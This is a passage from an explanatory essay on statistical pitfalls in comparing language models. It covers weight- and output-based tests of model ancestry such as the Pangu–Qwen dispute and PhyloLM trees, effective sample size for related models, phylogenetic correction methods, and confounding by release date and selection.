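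This version also works on models with different widths and numbers of layers, but it comes with no proof. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that nobody can move the gate weights separately without changing the output. In practice the score behaved like a p-value, spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and practically zero for the 69 related ones.

### The two Llamas in the emotion study

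Zhu and colleagues also used activation matching to find out which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when pruning it to make Llama 3.2 3B. They compared the hidden units in each of the larger model's 32 layers with those in each of the smaller model's 28 layers, and counted two layers as a match if the score fell below 0.0001. At that threshold, the expected number of false matches across all 896 comparisons is about 0.09. The matches show which 8B layers the 3B layers came from. Meta also cut the number of hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first layer, the remaining units come from throughout the original block, not just one end.

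The strongest match in Jeong's emotion study is therefore between a model and its descendant. Jeong chose this pair to see whether emotion geometry follows lineage regardless of size. The result is good evidence that the geometry can survive pruning and further training, but it doesn't show that two separately trained models arrived at the same geometry.

Jeong's main finding does not depend on this pair, though. The other nine correlations average about 0.82, compared with 0.83 for all ten. Inherited weights may still increase the agreement between models. In the five mature families, the base and instruct versions of a model also share weights, and they agree more closely than any two models from different developers. But models with common weights usually also share a developer, a tokenizer and much of their data, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much the weights contribute.

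### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has many parallel blocks of hidden units and uses only a few for each token. Within days a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B by *upcycling*, which turns an ordinary model that has already been trained into a mixture of experts and trains it further.

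*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple statistic, the standard deviation of all the numbers in each attention matrix. Each layer has four of these matrices, called Q, K, V and O, which control how information moves between tokens. The calculation therefore gives four sequences per model, with one value per layer. Yoon and colleagues rescaled each sequence to have mean 0 and variance 1, then correlated it with the corresponding sequence from another model.

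For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 (Q), 0.928 (K), 0.939 (V) and 0.973 (O), and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a documented common origin had nearly identical curves, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. The hidden-unit weights of Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B also followed similar patterns. Yoon and colleagues called the probability of this happening independently "extremely low" and concluded that Huawei had copied the model and misrepresented how it was made.

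On 5 July Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code. The notice is evidence of borrowed code, but a lab can borrow code without borrowing weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found a copy in a web archive.

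The weak point in the accusation is its claim of an "extremely low" probability, which Yoon and colleagues never estimated. Two sequences that both change smoothly with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin, so a correlation of 0.927 does not by itself show that two models are related. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise steadily. If similar architectures and training settings tend to produce similar trends across layers, separately trained models could easily score above 0.9.

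Yoon and colleagues computed p-values for their correlations, but the standard p-value for a correlation tests whether two sequences are uncorrelated, treating each layer as a separate observation. It doesn't test whether two models had separate origins. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) describes the lack of a usable p-value as a common failing of methods for detecting copied models.

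The missing number is a base rate: how often do two separately trained models of similar size and design score at least 0.927? It enters the argument through Bayes' rule:

odds of copying after the score = odds before × P(score this high if copied) / P(score this high if separate).

As an invented example, suppose the odds that Huawei copied the model start at 1 to 9, and that 90% of copied models score this high. If one in 1,000 pairs of separately developed models scores this high, the odds of copying rise to 100 to 1. If one in five does, they rise only to 1 to 2, so copying is still less likely than not.

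Twelve models make 66 pairs, which is too few to tell these cases apart. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent trials produces a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated pairs. The comparison set was also narrow, since nine of the fourteen models listed by Yoon and colleagues are Qwen models. Some correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and developers usually train different sizes in a family separately, so a pair may score near Pangu's without copied weights.

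A later experiment shows that the fingerprint can make unrelated models look related and can also miss a true descendant. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, trained small models from different random seeds on the same corpus of web text, then trained them further on either children's stories or code. The fingerprint gave 0.950 for an unrelated model that had started from a different seed, which is higher than Pangu's score. It gave 0.489, far below Pangu's score, for a true descendant further trained on code.

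These models had only 12 layers, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work below one billion parameters. The fingerprint did better at 7 billion parameters, where five models derived from Llama 2 scored between 0.948 and 1.000. But at that size, Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 only with models derived from it, so the result shows how often the method detects derived models but not how often it wrongly flags independently trained ones.

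The correlation therefore doesn't show whether Huawei copied Qwen. Both models are open, so activation matching could give a more reliable answer, for example by comparing each Pangu expert with the hidden units of the corresponding Qwen layer. Newer weight-based methods are also better tested. In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) tested their method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs and classified all of them correctly. By the same rule of thumb, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, or higher if the pairs overlap.

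Another risk is that methods that look for the most likely parent can assign one to a model that has none. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) correlate a different layer-by-layer statistic, which describes how the strength of a weight matrix is distributed across directions. They assign each model to the known base model it resembles most. This works well if the true parent is on the list, but a model trained from scratch would also get a parent, because one of the candidates always has the highest score.

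### Family trees from outputs

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on closed models, because they don't have the weights. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) instead adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. In the analogy, a model is a population, the opening of a sentence is a gene, and each possible next token is a variant of that gene. Two models are close if they continue the same sentence openings in similar ways, just as two human populations are closely related if they carry the same variants at similar frequencies.

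Yax and colleagues took 128 openings from recent collections of mathematics or code problems and had each model continue every one of them 32 times. Because tokenizers differ between models, Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token. Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's continuations of opening *g* that begin with *a*. The similarity of two models is

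S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum runs over all openings and continuations, and the distance is D = −log S.

Suppose the only opening is "I". Model 1 continues it with "like" 75% of the time and "love" 25% of the time, while model 2 does the reverse. Then S = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and the distance D is about 0.51. If the frequencies were identical, D would be 0.

Neighbour-joining can build the tree from the distance between each pair of models. It joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats until everything is connected.

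The sample had 111 open and 45 closed models. Yax and colleagues checked the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, because their developers had disclosed how they were made. The tree built from the mathematics openings matched the true one exactly, while the tree built from the code openings had the right branches but the wrong root. Across the larger sample, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly formed separate groups. For 31 of the closed models, the company's chat interface probably added hidden text to every prompt, so these models weren't continuing quite the same openings as the others. The researchers put these 31 in a separate tree with other chat models.

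A sample of language models often includes the ancestors of other models in it, whereas biologists can usually assume that the common ancestor of living species is extinct. Neighbour-joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, so it places Mistral 7B beside its descendants instead of at the point where they diverge.

Models can be close together in the tree for different reasons. OPT from Meta, Pythia from EleutherAI and Falcon-RW from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ended up close together, along with some of the smaller GPT-3 models, although different organisations trained them from scratch. Yax and colleagues attribute the grouping to training data, because OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW each learned from a version of Common Crawl, and they suggest that the GPT-3 models did too. This is plausible, but the tree alone can't confirm it, because models that are close through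 inherited weights, such as Mistral's descendants, look the same in the diagram.

*LLM DNA* also builds its tree by neighbour-joining, but it measures models differently, condensing each model's responses into a short vector so that models with similar behaviour get similar vectors. The vectors make large collections easier to compare, but they still summarise behaviour and so have the same ambiguity. Code Llama is a reason for caution here too, because its predictions are further from its parent's than some unrelated models' predictions are.

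### Ancestry that the tests miss

Tests on weights have the opposite problem, because they do not detect shared training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same corpus, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values from the weights stayed between 0.64 and 0.82 over 18 billion tokens of training, as expected for models with separate starting weights. Li and colleagues also kept the data order the same. Their test, which looks for lasting biases from the random starting weights, linked each trained model to its own starting point but not to models from other seeds. A test like this could probably have detected the duplicated starting weights in PolyPythia.

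On the two OLMo models, the activation matching score fell at each of the four checkpoints, from 0.81 to 0.03. This may well be chance, since four random values would be in descending order one time in 24, and the 141 independent pairs showed no excess of low scores. But the run covered only 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on, and a longer one would show whether learning from the same data eventually produces false matches.

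Zhu and colleagues' definition of independent training includes distillation, but one of their experiments shows that imitation can leave a trace in the weights. They replaced the hidden units in Vicuna 1.5, one layer at a time, with a randomly initialized block trained to reproduce the original block's output. Activation matching still linked the result to Llama 2. Ordinary distillation, which uses only the teacher's text, constrains individual layers much less.

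The first version of Vicuna was LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. A weight test can detect its relation to LLaMA but not to ChatGPT, because Vicuna has none of ChatGPT's weights. A comparison of outputs might show that Vicuna resembles ChatGPT, but it couldn't show whether the resemblance came from ChatGPT's answers or from web pages that both models were trained on.

The same limits apply to the weakest of Jeong's ten correlations, the 0.74 between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. If activation matching found no link between these models, inherited weights would be an unlikely explanation for their similar emotion geometry. The similarity could still come from training on the same web pages, training on answers from the same chatbot, or the English language itself. If a tree built from model outputs placed the two models close together, that result would be consistent with any of these three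 explanations.

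## Why related models do not count as independent observations

Researchers who know which models are related still have to decide how much evidence those models provide. Standard statistical tests assume that observations are independent. Two models with a common ancestor provide partly overlapping information, so counting them as separate observations overstates the evidence.

### Galton's problem

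Anthropologists faced this problem in 1889, when Edward Tylor compared customs of marriage and descent across several hundred societies and found that certain customs tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have inherited the customs from a common ancestor or copied them from each other, in which case Tylor had counted the same observation several times. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists and biologists later encountered the same problem, now called Galton's problem.

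Treating related cases as independent can be misleading, as a comparison of languages shows. In 2007 Hay and Bauer reported that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. *Computational Typology* (Jäger 2026) plots the two quantities for languages around the world, and there appears to be a very strong upward trend. But the languages with few speakers and those with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some regions it slopes downward. Although the plot has a dot for every language, the trend seems to come mostly from differences between a handful of regions.

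The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made the same argument about species in 1985. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) explains it with an extreme case. If 200 species descend from two ancestors, each with 100 identical descendants, measuring all 200 gives only two independent observations. Real descendants diverge, so the true number lies between 2 and 200, depending on how much they have changed.

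The number of independent observations also depends on the trait. Arcadia Science gives the example of the gene COX1, which differs at more than half of its sites even between some sibling species of animals, but is nearly identical in some distantly related plants. A thousand plants may therefore contain only a few distinct versions of it. Similarly, a set of language models can provide many independent observations of one internal statistic and few of another. Jeong found that emotions were best separated at the same layer in the base and instruct versions of each of four model families, so each pair is practically a single observation of that statistic.

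### Calculating the effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose a sample contains *n* models in families of *m* models each. Different families are unrelated, and any two models in the same family correlate at *r*, which is high when family members are similar compared with the spread across the whole sample. If one model's value has variance σ², the average over a family has variance

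σ² (1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

For unrelated models it would be σ² / m. A family is therefore worth m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent models, and the whole sample is worth

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If *r* is 0, every model counts in full. If *r* is 1, only the number of families matters.

This formula applies to the average of one statistic. Researchers more often ask whether two quantities are correlated across models, such as the size of a model's largest activations and its tendency to give way under pressure. A correlation coefficient is essentially an average of products, where each product is a model's deviation from the mean on one quantity times its deviation on the other. If the two quantities are unrelated, the products for two models in the same family correlate at r₁ × r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the within-family correlations of the two quantities. This value replaces *r* in the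 formula, so relatedness does little harm if either quantity is nearly uncorrelated within families.

As an invented example, take 24 models in four families of six, and let both quantities have a within-family correlation of 0.9. Then *r* is 0.81 and

effective n = 24 / (1 + 5 × 0.81) = 4.75,

or about 4.8 models. Suppose the two quantities correlate at 0.6 across the sample. With 24 independent models, the p-value would be about 0.002, which most researchers would call strong evidence. With 4.8 it is about 0.3, so a correlation this large could easily arise by chance. It would take a correlation of about 0.9 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.4 for 24 independent models.

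Adding more models from the same four families hardly helps, because the effective sample size stays below 4 / 0.81, or about 4.9, no matter how many are added. About ten families of six models each would be enough for a correlation of 0.6 to reach the threshold.

This calculation is approximate. It assumes that the families are the same size and unrelated to one another, and the usual test for a correlation wasn't designed for 4.8 observations. Four families also give only a rough estimate of the within-family correlations. The formula is useful for judging whether a sample is closer to 5 independent cases or to 24, but it can't justify a precise p-value.

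### Why 14 models do not make 91 independent pairs

Many comparisons of model internals produce one score per pair of models, which can inflate the count of independent observations even when the models are unrelated. Fourteen models form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, but each model appears in 13 of them. If one model has unusual activations, 13 scores change together.

Suppose each score is the sum of two contributions, one from each model in the pair. Two scores that share a model then correlate at 0.5, and scores with no model in common are unrelated. Every pair shares a model with 24 other pairs, so the average of all 91 scores is worth

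91 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) = 7

independent scores. Seven is also the number of pairs one gets by using each of the 14 models only once. The effective number is higher if the scores depend partly on something specific to each pair, and lower if some of the models are related.

Jeong's six instruct models form 15 pairs, and the five pairs that include Gemma-3 have the five lowest correlations. This is evidence that one model is unusual, which is a much weaker result than five independent findings of poor agreement.

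### Counting the models in real studies

Jeong treats all twelve checkpoints as separate observations when relating anisotropy to model size, and reports a p-value of 0.0011. The checkpoints are six pairs of base and instruct models. The two models in each pair have the same size and nearly the same anisotropy (a within-pair correlation of about 0.98), so the formula gives an effective sample size of about six.

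The table below recounts Jeong's data in different ways. Every row except the first uses the average anisotropy of each base and instruct pair.

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Spearman correlation of size and anisotropy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint | 12 | −0.82 | 0.001 |
| Each base and instruct pair | 6 | −0.83 | 0.06 |
| Each developer, with Llama 3.1 8B for Meta | 5 | −0.90 | 0.08 |
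| Each developer, with Llama 3.2 3B for Meta | 5 | −1.00 | 0.02 |

The correlation is strong in every row, and Jeong says effect size should count for more than the p-value. But the strength of the evidence depends on which of the two Llama models represents Meta, and there is no good reason to prefer either one.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) follows up Hollowell's work with a more lopsided sample of six models, all from Google's Gemma 2 family, with a base and an instruct version at each of three sizes. All six have the same core emotion geometry. Among the base models, the main axis accounts for 31.6% of the variation between emotions at 2 billion parameters and 26.7% at 27 billion, although the researchers had predicted an increase. These results are evidence about Gemma 2, but they count as only a single case when generalizing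 to other language models.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 base models: six from Qwen2.5, six from EleutherAI's Pythia, four each from Meta and Mistral AI, two from Gemma 2 and one from DeepSeek. They measured how a model's representation of a word moves when the prompt changes, for instance from naming a concept to asking about a typical situation involving it. They used CKA to measure how similar these movements were in Qwen2.5 32B and the other models. The similarity rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.78, p below 0.001), but much less clearly with its size (0.31, p = 0.24). They conclude that similarity follows capability more closely than size.

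Hu and colleagues had no MMLU scores for Pythia, which leaves 16 models to compare with Qwen2.5 32B, and their p-values match a test that treats those 16 as independent. Five of the 16 also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Mistral AI made three others by pruning and distilling a larger model that the study also includes. The 16 come from only five developers. If they counted as only five independent observations, a correlation of 0.78 would have a p-value of about 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.98, which is far too wide to show that capability matters more than size. Five is probably too low, though, because MMLU scores vary widely within families, ranging from 47.5 to 79.7 among the five smaller Qwen2.5 models.

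### How often models make the same mistakes

The best estimates of how strongly models correlate come from their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published results on multiple-choice questions, including those of 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

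Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures have an expected agreement of about 0.40. A shared developer adds 0.066 and a shared architecture adds 0.076. Models of similar size also agree more. More accurate models agree more too, even when they have no known connection. On Helm, expected agreement is 0.135 higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer adds only 0.022.

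Some of this agreement may have a cause other than shared ancestry. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and capable models may give them more often for that reason. The regression's standard errors, which are as small as 0.001, are credible only if they account for the repeated use of the same models. The regression has one row per pair, so 349 models produce 60,726 rows, and each model appears in 348 of them.

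Researchers who use panels of language models as judges have applied the effective sample size formula directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

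9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Difficult questions explain only a little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

Family membership made little difference in Kohli's study. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops. Errors there correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent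 votes.

These figures describe outputs, so they can't simply replace *r* in a study of internals. Two models may give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, or have similar internals and answer differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined internals more directly, using activations from 15 open models in five families. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a claim is true. The probes' errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With a different kind of probe, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated. This is only one internal measurement, and a probe's errors depend partly on the claims it was trained on.

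If ten models all inherited something from the same web pages, their agreement on a feature is weaker evidence that the feature arises independently. But an influence that shifts every model by the same amount doesn't affect a correlation between two quantities across models, because subtracting the mean removes it. Shared influences distort the correlation when some models have more in common than others.

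### Choosing one model per family

The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family. Linguists have sampled languages this way for decades. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe a 50-language sample in which Revere Perkins allowed at most one language per family and one per cultural region. Critics noticed that three of the languages, Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, might belong to a single larger family. Languages from unrelated families may also have borrowed from each other, and the linguist Matthew Dryer considered the possibility that the whole world is in effect one connected region.

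The method also discards most of the data. Macklin-Cordes and Round conclude that linguists may be unable to build a sample that is both independent and large enough for statistics. The shortage is worse for language models. Four independent families can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a two-sided test based on ranks cannot give a p-value below 2/24, or 0.083, even if the two rankings match perfectly. With five families, the minimum is 0.017. The result can also depend on which model someone keeps, as the two Llamas show.

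### Averaging within families

Averaging the results of all the models in a family avoids having to pick one model. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data with and without this averaging. They tested six text-to-speech models from three families on sentences that repeat a word many times, and on sentences of the same length without the repetition. The models read far fewer of the repetitive sentences correctly. The gap was 76.7 percentage points (95% interval 68.4 to 84.4) when each model counted once, and 75.4 points (71.1 to 78.9) when each family counted once.

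Having half as many observations should not make an estimate more precise. The three family averages are 71.1, 76.1 and 78.9, and the narrower interval runs from the lowest to the highest. Bootstrapping produces this interval because it repeatedly draws random samples from the data, and no sample of these three values can average less than the lowest or more than the highest. A standard t-interval for the same three averages would run from about 66 to 85. Averaging also hides differences within families. The two Qwen3-TTS models have gaps of 92.1 and 60.0 points, which are further apart than any two family averages.

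### Random intercepts and slopes

A *mixed-effects model* keeps every observation and estimates how much families differ. For a model in family *f*, it assumes

y = α + u_f + (β + b_f) x + e,

where *x* and *y* are the two quantities of interest, β is the average slope across families, and *e* is whatever is left over. The *random intercept* u_f lets a whole family have higher or lower values of *y*. The *random slope* b_f lets the relationship between *x* and *y* be stronger in some families than in others.

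An analysis with random intercepts but no random slope assumes that a change in *x* goes with the same change in *y* in every family. If one family contributes many models and has an unusually steep slope, the analysis may report that slope with great confidence as if it held in all families.

Including the random slope doesn't solve the shortage of families. The software has only one slope per family from which to estimate how much slopes vary. With four families, it may well estimate the variation as zero, which brings back the assumption of equal slopes. If *x* hardly varies within families, as with size in Jeong's base and instruct pairs, there are no separate slopes to estimate. The method also treats all members of a family as equally related and all families as equally unrelated, so it would treat Llama 3.2 3B as no closer to its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, than to Llama 2.

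Borodin and colleagues could make only a rough prediction about a fourth model family from their results on three. Their mixed-effects estimate of the average gap was 76.4 points, with an interval from 63.2 to 89.2. When they used a similar method to predict the gap for a new architecture, they got 65.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 93.3. They then tested a model from a fourth family and found a gap of 64.4 points. This was close to the prediction, but almost any positive gap would have fallen within the interval.

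### Contrasts and generalised least squares

Felsenstein's solution was to use the family tree. Suppose species A and B split from one ancestor and C and D from another. The difference between A and B reflects only what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between C and D. His method, *independent contrasts*, starts with these differences between sister species, then estimates their ancestors' values, takes the differences between those, and continues down to the root. A tree with *n* species gives *n* − 1 contrasts, which researchers can treat as independent.

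Longer branches allow more time for change, so researchers divide each contrast by the square root of the branch length between the two species. If traits drift at random, this puts the contrasts on the same scale, because the expected squared difference grows in proportion to branch length. Researchers then correlate the contrasts for two traits to test whether the traits evolve together.

The method gives eleven contrasts when applied to Jeong's twelve checkpoints. Six compare a base model with its own instruct version, which is the same size, so only five are useful for estimating the effect of size. Contrasts make good use of the available data, but they can't increase the number of independent families in the sample.

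*Generalised least squares* does the same job in a more flexible way. Researchers list the expected correlation between every two models in a table V, and estimate the relationship as

β̂ = (Xᵀ V⁻¹ X)⁻¹ Xᵀ V⁻¹ y,

where X holds the explanatory variables and y the outcomes. The inverse of V gives less weight to information that several models share. Suppose we want the average of three models, two of which correlate at 0.9 while the third is unrelated to either. An ordinary average gives each a third of the weight. Generalised least squares gives the two relatives about 26% each and the third model 49%, and the effective sample size is 2.05. If V comes from a tree with random drift, the estimated slope is the same as with independent contrasts.

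Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend such methods to linguists because the methods keep all the data and adapt the statistics to it. The methods work less well for language models because they depend on a believable tree and branch lengths. Developers change recipes deliberately and sometimes drastically, so random drift describes these changes poorly. *LLM DNA* offers a tree inferred from outputs, with longer branches for Qwen and Gemma than for Llama, but those lengths measure changes in behaviour. A family could change its behaviour quickly while its anisotropy stays almost the same. Even a perfect tree would not remove bias from any confounder that differs between families.

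### When the ancestry is unknown or has several branches

If models have an undisclosed relationship, any of these corrections will overestimate the number of independent models. Kim and colleagues found a possible example in Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. The two models were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. That rate was 97% for two Llama models, one of which Meta built on a close relative of the other. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models, and an analysis that sorted models by developer would treat them as unrelated.

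Researchers who measure similarity instead of relying on documentation have to choose a measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared its own measure of how differently models generate text with PhyloLM's distance on 30 models, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. One likely reason is that PhyloLM uses only the first few characters of a reply, and these were largely conventional openings because the models answered through chat interfaces. Each measure would give a different table V, and perhaps a different conclusion. The correction may also be circular if researchers estimate relatedness from the same similarities they want to explain, in which case it may remove genuine convergence along with inheritance.

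Models with several parents are even harder to handle. Independent contrasts require a tree, in which each model has only one parent, but Vicuna has two, LLaMA and ChatGPT. Generalised least squares can handle this in principle, because the matrix V only has to contain the correlation between each pair of models, and Vicuna could have a high correlation with both parents. But researchers have to choose those correlations, and the right values depend on the statistic. Vicuna's largest activations are probably almost the same size as LLaMA's, while ChatGPT may have more influence on a direction related to the tone of Vicuna's answers.

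Researchers can repeat the analysis with several plausible versions of V, including one that treats suspected relatives as related. If a correlation remains distinguishable from zero in all of them, it doesn't depend on guessing the ancestry correctly. With only four or five families, few correlations are likely to meet this standard.

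## Confounding between families and statistical adjustment

Studying more families would raise the effective sample size, but it wouldn't show which part of a training recipe causes a pattern. When developers start a new family, they usually change the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser settings together, so a comparison between families reflects their combined effect.

Suppose the size of a model's largest activations, *y*, depends on an optimiser setting *x* and on the quality of the training data *z*:

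y = βx + γz + e.

Suppose also that labs with a higher *x* tend to have better data, so that *z* rises by δ for each unit of *x*. A researcher who has no record of *z* and regresses *y* on *x* will on average get a slope of

β + γδ.

If β is 0, γ is 2 and δ is 0.5, the slope is 1, although the optimiser setting has no effect. The expression doesn't include the number of models, so with 500 families the researcher would get a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. Recording *z* and adding it to the regression would solve the problem, but only if some labs combine a high *x* with poor data. If every lab changes *x* and *z* together, no regression can separate their effects.

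### Exchangeability

A difference between two groups of models reflects a causal effect only if the groups are *exchangeable*. König and colleagues define this as

Y(a) ⊥ A for every a,

where *A* is the version of the recipe that a developer actually chose, *Y(a)* is the outcome the model would have had under version *a*, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Suppose some labs adopt a new optimiser and others keep the old one. The two groups are exchangeable if, had they all kept the old optimiser, their models would have had the same distribution of outcomes, and likewise if they had all switched.

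Random assignment makes groups exchangeable on average, but labs don't choose optimisers at random. A lab that tries a new optimiser may also have more money, newer data and more experienced engineers. Researchers can't tell from observational data whether exchangeability holds, because they see each model's outcome only under the recipe its developer used.

Researchers can instead rely on a weaker assumption, *conditional exchangeability*. They compare only models that are alike in certain recorded respects, such as size, tokenizer and year, and assume that among these, the models with the change and those without it are exchangeable. Each set of similar models must then include both kinds. Ten yes-or-no choices in a recipe give 1,024 combinations, far more than the number of well-documented families. A regression can still produce an estimate when most combinations are empty, but it relies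 on further assumptions, such as that effects are linear and add up.

König and colleagues also require that one model's recipe doesn't affect another model's outcome. Distillation violates this. If lab A changes its data and lab B trains on the outputs of A's model, B's model may pick up part of the effect even though B changed nothing. Comparing A with B would then probably understate the effect.

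### Newer and older models

Release date is an important confounder because so much of a recipe changes with it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

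Better architectures could explain this, but so could more training on test-like tasks, because developers began adding instruction data to pretraining around that time. Outsiders can't see how much of this training a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same further training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They then found no significant difference between newer and older models.

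They then checked whether practice could produce such a gap. The extra training raised older models' scores by slightly more than the original gap between newer and older models, and giving it to both groups removed the gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, but they had a large one when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to choose. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge.

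Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 initially looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computing power, but after the same extra-training adjustment, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

This reading assumes that the extra training brings all models to the same level of practice, and that practice late in training works like practice during pretraining. König and colleagues add that the adjusted scores instead measure how well a model adapts to the task. Studies of model internals face another difficulty, because further training changes the weights and activations that researchers want to compare.

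Release date could also explain why Hu and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores are more similar to Qwen2.5 32B. Recent models may score higher because they were trained on multiple-choice questions, and they may resemble Qwen2.5 because their developers used similar recent data. MMLU score and similarity would then correlate even if capability did not affect how a model represents concepts. An easy check would be to score MMLU without listing the answer options, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this removed the advantage of newer models.

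Adjusting for a recorded variable can also go wrong if developers choose its value based on other parts of the training recipe. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines estimates of how fast training algorithms improve, which researchers calculate by dividing the yearly gain in performance by the gain from additional data. If developers with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data, researchers will underestimate the gain from data and so overestimate the rate of progress. The estimated return to data among existing models was about 0.04, well below the figure from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. A rough correction suggests that the usual method overstates progress by a factor of about nine.

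### Models that labs never release

Outsiders see only the models that labs choose to publish. König and colleagues describe the decision to publish as a *collider*, which is a variable that two or more others influence. Two unrelated properties that both influence this decision can become correlated when researchers look only at published models.

Suppose half of all training runs use 8-bit arithmetic and half, independently, develop extremely large activations. Each property is harmless alone, but together they ruin a model, so labs release every model except those with both. Then none of the released 8-bit models have extremely large activations, while half of the other released models do. The correlation between the two properties is −0.5, and a researcher might well conclude that 8-bit arithmetic prevents large activations.

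Selection can produce similarities too. If models without a certain feature perform badly and labs discard them, every public model will have the feature, even if training often fails to produce it.

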